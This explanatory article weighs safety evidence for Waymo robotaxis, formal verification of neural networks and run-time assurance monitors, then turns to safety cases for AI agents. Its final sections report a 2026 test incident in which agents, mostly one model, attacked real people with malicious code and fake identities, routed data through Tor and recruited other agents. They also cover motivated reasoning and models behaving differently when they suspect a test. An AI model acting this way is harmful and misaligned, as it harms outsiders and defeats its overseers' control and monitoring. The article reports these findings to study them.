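Waymo, which publishes running figures for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, reports that the total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that the company gives. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only random variation in Waymo's own count.

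| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The headline 95% reduction therefore rests on about three crashes. Even the lower end of its interval is a large improvement, but small changes in the count would shift the estimate. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If six more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 84%.

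Figures for single cities can be more misleading than combined figures. Waymo reported no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2. This is a 100% reduction, but average human drivers would also have a 30% chance of no serious crashes over that distance. The Los Angeles figures are better evidence because Waymo reported no serious crashes there, while human drivers would be expected to have about ten.

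That run in Los Angeles may already be over. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash there on 26 July 2026, after the period the figures cover. The car seriously injured the pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. The same register lists crashes with reported serious or life-threatening injuries in Los Angeles in September, Atlanta in October and Phoenix in November. According to these entries, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in all four crashes. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault, so some or all of these may enter the next count. Four in under five months would be a higher rate than three in the whole record to June, though probably still well below the human rate.

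### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give the American death rate for 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about 3.3 deaths.

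At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. In January 2025, according to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died. One death in 271.3 million miles gives an upper bound of about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. The record is therefore compatible with a death rate far below the human rate or somewhat above it. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes motorways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

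The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too. But this again infers the rate of a rarer event from that of a more common one, and assumes that the two rise and fall together.

### Objections to the figures

Waymo's employees wrote much of the research, and critics have called for more independent evaluations, as Quartz reported. The company replies that the research uses legally required crash reports and has passed peer review, and that it publishes its data for others to check. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It puts Waymo's rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure.

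For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. These figures depend on the IIHS researchers' judgment of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They included 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and if they had included 96, the overall reduction would have been about 52%.

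Even this study is not fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. The other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also want companies to release their mileage and independent researchers to have access to the data.

The choice of benchmark is harder to settle. Average human driving includes driving by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. By a rough calculation, using sober, attentive drivers as the benchmark would weaken Waymo's result but not overturn it. If half of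 the 58 expected serious crashes were attributed to impaired or inattentive drivers, but all the miles to sober, attentive ones, the benchmark would fall to 29 crashes. Waymo's three crashes would then be a 90% reduction, and the interval would widen to between 70% and 98%.

The human figures also need correcting for crashes that drivers never report. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

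The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark makes the comparison fairer by excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where the robotaxis drive most, but it does not adjust for the time of day. The record still supports a safety claim only for this operating domain, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

Finally, the software keeps changing, and the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Strictly, the mile count n in the 3/n bound restarts with every release. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release that lasted a month would cover about 17 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 3.6 serious crashes. Waymo could show that the release was better than the human average only if the release had no serious crashes that month, and even then only barely.

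Waymo replies that recent versions account for most of the miles, that splitting the data would leave too little to analyse, and that it checks each release against its safety case before using it. The results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as the current figure. This makes a large hidden decline in safety unlikely so far, but a future update could still introduce a serious fault.

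### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus, and in October NHTSA opened an investigation. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

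A fault in Waymo's software could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it. Waymo changed the software and told NHTSA that every affected car had the fix by 17 November 2025. On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. An American recall can consist of a software update, so the cars did not have to go back to a workshop.

NHTSA found that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it identified took place after 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 it opened a new inquiry, known as a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is not public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March.

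The incidents show that the fix did not end the problem at once, but the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo's fleet was growing, so its cars would have met more buses after the fix than before it, and schools may have been watching more closely. A lack of citations does not prove that the violations stopped, because a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone reporting it.

All of this is consistent with Waymo's crash figures. The company's recall filing reported no collisions, as The Machine Record notes, so the violations it covered did not add to the crash count. Stopped school buses are also a tiny part of all driving. A car could pass every one of them and still have an excellent crash rate, because the children the rule is meant to protect would usually not be in the way.

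A safety case therefore needs a separate claim about school buses, with evidence measured in encounters with buses instead of miles. This evidence is much easier to collect than evidence about deaths. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars commit a violation less than once in 1,000 encounters. Engineers could stage many of these encounters on a test track, with different buses, road layouts and lighting, before they release the software.

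## What can be proved before use, and what can be enforced during use?

Because testing can miss rare failures, engineers also use formal verification and run-time assurance. Formal verification, or mathematical proof, can cover every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody tests. Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller, which may be wrong, with a simple, trusted monitor that hands control to a safe backup before an error does harm.

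### Proof for a network with two units

Many neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A tiny network with one input, x, and two such units might compute:

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. If they tested x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, they would never see an output above 1, but they would leave infinitely many values in between untested.

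The method of proof that takes the least computation is to track the smallest and largest value each unit can take. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2. Since x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, the second unit ranges from 0 to 1. The output must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. They allow the first unit to be 2 while the second is 0, which cannot happen because both depend on the same x.

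Splitting the problem at x = 1 solves this. Below 1, the second unit is off, so the output is simply x and ranges from 0 to 1. Above 1, both units are on, and the output is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The true range is 0 to 1, which proves the claim. (The tool has to simplify the formula in the upper half. Plain intervals would still give 0 to 2 there.)

Splitting becomes slow because each extra unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

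Modern tools therefore split as little as possible. They compute bounds for the whole problem and stop if these prove the claim. If not, they search for a counterexample, then divide the problem in two, either by splitting an input's range or by treating one unit as on in one half and off in the other. They repeat this for each half and drop any part they have proved.

The leading tools need fewer splits because they enclose each unit between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is never below the line x − 1, so the output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. When x is between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is also never above the line x/2, so the output is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. These bounds give the exact range, 0 to 1, without any split. In a large network, the small gaps between the lines and the true curve add up from layer to layer, so the tools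 still have to split.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The founding case for this research was ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, and scores five options: carry on, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

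Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a fault between the points they tested. Katz and colleagues extended a standard method for solving linear constraints to handle ReLU units, splitting on a unit only after several attempts to repair it had failed. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on when an intruder is directly ahead, under the conditions they specified. They also proved a harder property, about distant and slow intruders, for 41 networks, taking about 2.7 hours per network on average, but ran out of time on four others.

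Some of the properties turned out to be false. One stated that carrying on should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks were meant to favour repeating their previous advice. In this case, the verification had exposed a mistake in the engineers' specification rather than in the networks.

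An annual competition now measures progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with time limits averaging under two minutes per question. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results for some of the tasks.

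| Task of the networks | Parameters per network | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is right in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates stay in range and move in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Setting a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Settings break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
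| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying photographs (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 123 of 200 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 36 of 45 |

The 94% includes 1,080 questions, nearly a third of the total, about a single network with about 4,000 parameters. The winner settled all of them, and its rate on the remaining questions is 91%. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the winner did better on a network with 138 million parameters than on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and on how much the input may vary, and some of the questions about the large network allow only one pixel to change.

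The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to self-driving cars and the least encouraging. All 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved that any of these networks would keep its label for a sign under the allowed changes. The networks are unusual because they store most of their weights as plus or minus one to save memory, so the result may not carry over to the detectors in real cars.

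Splitting accounts for much of the progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, settled 46% of the questions. (It also ran without the graphics processor that the leading tools used.)

The tools can be wrong too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The benchmark on the small transformers was unlikely to expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions in that benchmark, far more than the winner, but gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other tasks. The organisers want each tool eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such checks matter more as AI writes the tools. A team at Stony Brook University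 used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to build the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 questions with no incorrect answers.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property someone has written down. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can write "if the intruder is within this distance and directly ahead, advise a turn" because the network receives distance and angle as numbers. For a network that receives camera images, the equivalent would be "if the image contains a pedestrian, report a pedestrian", but nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels contain a pedestrian.

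*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, a torso, arms and a head, but points out that these parts are just as hard to specify. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that a formal specification of "correctly classifies pedestrians" is impossible for such tools.

Researchers usually prove robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change its label. This is useful against tampering and camera noise, but it does not show that the label is correct. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. If a classifier mistakes a crouching woman for a litter bin, a robustness proof may show only that it will make the same mistake when the light changes slightly.

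Engineers can get closer to the property they want in several ways. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes including a simulator in the proof. Engineers set the simulator to draw a pedestrian at a given place, so they know what the picture contains and can check whether the network finds the pedestrian for every setting in a range. *Generate and Verify* uses a learned image generator in a similar way. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) instead trains an extra component to recognise the relevant condition, and applies this method to a network from Audi that tells a car where to steer.

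Each of these replaces "all pedestrians" with something narrower, such as all the pedestrians that the simulator can draw. Testing is still needed to show whether those resemble real pedestrians. The approach works better when the object has a simple, known shape, such as a runway, which has fixed markings and does not move. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) models how a camera on a landing aircraft forms its image, and expresses that model as a second neural network with weights chosen by hand, so that a tool can analyse the camera and the controller together.

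*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests another option, which is to start from the control task rather than specify vision in general. For example, engineers may be able to state how a car's steering angle should respond when the camera image rotates, without defining everything the image might contain.

Even a correct proof about a network may establish little about the aircraft or car it controls. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. They started from every situation in which two aircraft are dangerously close, worked out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They kept stepping back one second at a time until they ran out of possible earlier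 situations or reached one in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed. They still found collisions in a version of the system that used rounding, and confirmed that collisions also occurred with the original networks. The system could therefore let aircraft collide despite proofs that the networks advise a turn in particular situations. They could prove the rounded version safe only for a narrower range of the drone's own speeds. Their result concerns an early prototype, but it shows why engineers need to verify the networks and the motion of the aircraft together.

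The network on board may also compute different results from the one in the proof. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer cannot store the intermediate result exactly. The order of operations can also change the answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect this change.

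An attacker has to plant that kind of fault on purpose. Ordinary rounding is more likely to matter when an output lies very close to its limit, so engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stricter limit than they need. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues describe as promising because it keeps rounding errors within known bounds.

### Enforcing a limit while the system runs

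Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller that they cannot verify, such as a neural network, by pairing it with a backup that is simple enough to verify. When the main controller proposes an action, a monitor checks the state of the vehicle and works out whether the backup could still keep it safe if the action went ahead. If it could, the action goes through. Otherwise, a switch passes control to the backup. The main controller may get control back once the danger has passed.

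Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup system slows the car at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to slow, and another 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres while it brakes, so the monitor must switch to the backup before the obstacle is less than 50 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 52 metres.

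This argument doesn't depend on how the neural network works. The network could accelerate towards a wall, and the car would still stop in time, provided the calculation allowed for the speed it might gain before the brakes respond. But the argument does depend on using the right figure for braking deceleration. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the car would need 90 metres to stop. If the monitor still switched at 50 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 32 mph.

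For an aircraft, which cannot stop, the calculation is harder. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state, s, and calculates a safety margin:

h_I(s) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, s)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ_b(θ, s)) }

φ_b(θ, s) is the state the aircraft would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and h is the aircraft's distance from a limit, such as a minimum altitude. The first term checks that after T seconds the aircraft would be in a condition the backup can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. The second term is the closest the aircraft would come to the limit during those T seconds. If h_I is zero or more, the backup still works. For the braking car at speed v and distance d, the formula simplifies to d − (0.5v + v²/10), which is zero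 when d is 50 metres and v is 20 m/s.

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's rather than switching abruptly between them, and gives the backup more weight as the margin shrinks. Far from any limit, the pilot has full control.

### The X-62A and the rules for aircraft

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter whose computers can run experimental flight controls. A human pilot flew fourteen scenarios over five flights, sometimes deliberately trying to break limits on altitude, acceleration or location. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits every time. Fourteen successes are too few to rule out even fairly frequent failures, so the flights are more useful as a check that the mathematical model matched the real aircraft.

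Learned controllers have flown the X-62A too, in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team that trained a new type of network and had it flying the aircraft within six months. In 2023 a learned controller flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over, but DARPA said they did not have to during the dogfights.

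Published evidence that run-time assurance can keep a learned controller safe in this aircraft comes mostly from simulation and planning. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by trial and error flew a simulated X-62A while a related system kept the aircraft within its limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of a neural network controller, included a safety pilot ready to take control at any time. The tests with a human pilot are still relevant because Guardrails treats a command the same way whether a person or a program issues it, but a learned controller might produce sequences of commands that no pilot would try.

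The standards organisation ASTM International has standardised this architecture for aviation as F3269. The 2017 version covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. The standard describes how a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can keep a function within set limits when it is too complex for conventional assurance. Engineers then concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor, switch and recovery functions.

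EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also wants evidence about the learned component itself. Its new concept of learning assurance calls for much the same evidence about data, training and testing as AMLAS, the York method for learned components.

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed a W-shaped process for checking trained models. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and checks on the way up. The W adds a second V because they check the trained model twice, before and after installing it on the aircraft's computer. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes how the American regulator, the FAA, tested a Daedalean system that uses a camera to guide small aircraft to a runway. The system detected runways from up to 5 km away, and the trial found the W-shaped process compatible with the FAA's rules.

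In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal prepares the industry for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). It does not cover more autonomous systems (Level 3). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular branches of aviation. EASA's (2026) September summary of its approach for Asian and Pacific regulators listed NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance on AI. Manufacturers therefore know roughly what evidence EASA will want, but have mostly drafts to work from.

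### How run-time assurance can fail

A monitor is no help if it receives the same wrong information as the controller. If a car's only camera misses a pedestrian, the controller carries on, and the monitor calculates that the car has enough room to stop before the next detected object. The usual remedy is to give the monitor a different type of sensor, such as radar, but the two sensors may still fail together. If each sensor missed one obstacle in 1,000, and a tenth of the camera's misses happened in heavy spray that also blinded the radar, both would miss at least one obstacle in 10,000, instead of the one in a million expected if their misses were independent. Engineers therefore have to look for conditions that affect both sensors, and make the car slow down or stop driving in those conditions.

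The backup can be dangerous too. Hard braking may cause a rear-end collision, and a fighter that pulls up to avoid the ground may climb into the path of another aircraft. The guarantee for Guardrails assumes that engineers have supplied a backup manoeuvre that works and an accurate model of the aircraft. They can check the backup more thoroughly than the main controller because the backup does much less. They can also provide several backups, such as braking, changing lane and pulling over, and let the monitor choose one that is safe at that moment. But this makes the monitor more complicated, and it may need a learned component of its own to assess the traffic in the next lane.

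False alarms are a serious problem because a monitor makes so many decisions. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggered the brakes, each car would brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving, and its owner might well turn the system off. Engineers could require two alarms in a row, which at 20 m/s adds 2 metres to the stopping distance. This filters out isolated errors, but not those caused by a shadow or metal sign that the sensor misreads for a whole second. Gradual intervention makes the remaining false alarms less harmful, since a brief, light touch of the brakes is less dangerous than an emergency stop.

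The hardest inputs to guard against are unfamiliar ones. Some monitors include a detector that scores how much an image differs from the training data and triggers the backup if the score is too high. A simple version uses the network's own confidence, but a network can be 95% confident that a crouching woman is a litter bin. More elaborate detectors estimate how likely an image is, given the training data, but these can also fail. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than those photographs. Engineers also have to tune a detector on unfamiliar images they have thought of, which may not resemble the ones the system eventually encounters.

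For many hazards, the monitor does not need to identify objects. A delivery robot that stays a metre away from every solid object will not knock over the crouching woman, whatever label its classifier gives her. Engineers can also write down and prove a rule about distance. A red light is different because the danger depends on what the signal means, so the robot has to read it. The monitor would need another source of that information, such as a radio message from the traffic light. Without one, the company can keep the robot away from junctions where it might misread the signal, as Starship did in Tallinn.

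## Do these methods work for general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a large language model that plans and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many kinds of task. Some methods engineers use for cars and aircraft also work for these agents. But engineers usually cannot say in advance where an agent will operate, and they cannot assume it will behave in use as it did in tests.

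### What changes with a language model

SACE, the York method for whole systems, starts from the operating domain. Engineers can describe this domain for an office robot by listing features such as walls and doors. A manager who asks an AI agent to find out why sales fell and fix the problem sets no such limits, so the agent might read a database, email a customer or change a price. If the agent has a browser, its environment includes every public website. AMLAS, the companion method, is designed for conventional learned components such as a sign detector, not large language models.

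A sign detector only draws boxes on an image, which do no harm unless the car acts on them, whereas an agent's commands take effect with whatever access its user has given it.

An agent's behaviour also varies with the wording of a request, and testers cannot try every wording. The agent itself writes some of the text it responds to. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it summarises its work and continues from the summary, a step engineers call compaction. A mistake in the summary can affect everything that follows.

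The model may change too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies build on a model that another firm maintains and may update without notice. Waymo, by contrast, decides for itself when to release new driving software.

Finally, a language model may detect clues that it is being tested, and some models write in their reasoning that they probably are. A stop-sign detector, by contrast, responds to a picture in the same way whether or not anyone is grading it.

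### Arguments for the safety of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have three main ways to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

One is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. A developer might claim that its model cannot guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and test it on the necessary steps. The testers have to try as hard as a determined criminal would, with good tools and the model's filters switched off, because a weaker test could miss what the model can do. They also need to test the version that is released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) looks at whether developers ran their final tests on that version. Inability is probably the easiest of these claims to test, but it may not hold for the next model.

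Another argument is that safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who can use the model, would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. The best evidence that safeguards work comes from having skilled people try to get past them. Developers often use several at once, and Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether they fail independently or together. Engineers face the same question with a car's camera and radar, since heavy spray could impair both at once.

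A developer can also argue that the model is disposed to behave well, and so would not cause the harm even if it could. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that the company's summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its evidence included simulated opportunities for sabotage and tests by an outside group, Apollo Research. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that ran its own sabotage tests on advanced models, acknowledges that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success. Good behaviour in 1,000 ordinary scenarios would not rule that out.

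Feakins and colleagues object that researchers working on such arguments use the term "safety case" but neglect much of the practice behind it. As they see it, a developer declares a finished model safe because tests have found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made choices throughout its design that reduced the chance of failure, and the final tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training and to use the safety case when deciding, for example, what a model learns about weapons. They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

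Feakins and colleagues are right that a safety case written just before release comes too late to change much. But engineers know much more about which design choices make an engine safer than about which training choices make a model behave well, so a longer record of training choices would not necessarily justify much more confidence. Still, after an incident in 2026, OpenAI said in a statement quoted on the blog thezvi that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

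Lee and colleagues offer a more practical proposal, a set of templates for AI safety cases. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, and supply patterns for problems that older safety cases rarely faced. One pattern is for tasks with no known correct answer. Their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders. Nobody can look up the best bid, so a developer might instead argue that the system does no worse than human assessors. Another pattern covers what to do when the model is updated.

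These patterns suit changing models better than a document that engineers write once and file away does. But a comparison is only reliable if its baseline is, and Lee and colleagues note that nobody may ever have certified the people or software that an AI system replaces. Evaluating tenders is also a far narrower task than many that companies give to agents.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities, and gave them internet access so they could download tools.

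According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

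The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents around this time, with different technical causes. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common factor was a lack of monitoring.

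AISI gives several causes for the agents' misbehaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

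Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but this estimate is unreliable because the usual statistics for test results assume that one run does not affect the next, and here some did. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

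### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI investigated whether this explained the attack and published a summary in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

The researchers restarted the task from a compaction summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and used another model to simulate the internet. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

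With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack or prepared to in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let it continue. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. The term describes a pattern in the model's output, whether or not the model has motives. The result weakens any safety argument that relies on asking a model what it would do, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then act against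 it.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not try, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
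|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
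| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 support different safety arguments. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so its result is evidence of inability. A more capable model with the same disposition might carry on. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, which is better evidence of a good disposition. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

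All these rates come from hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had already failed. They are not estimates of how often the models attack people in ordinary use.

### When a model recognises the test

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

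There is some direct evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

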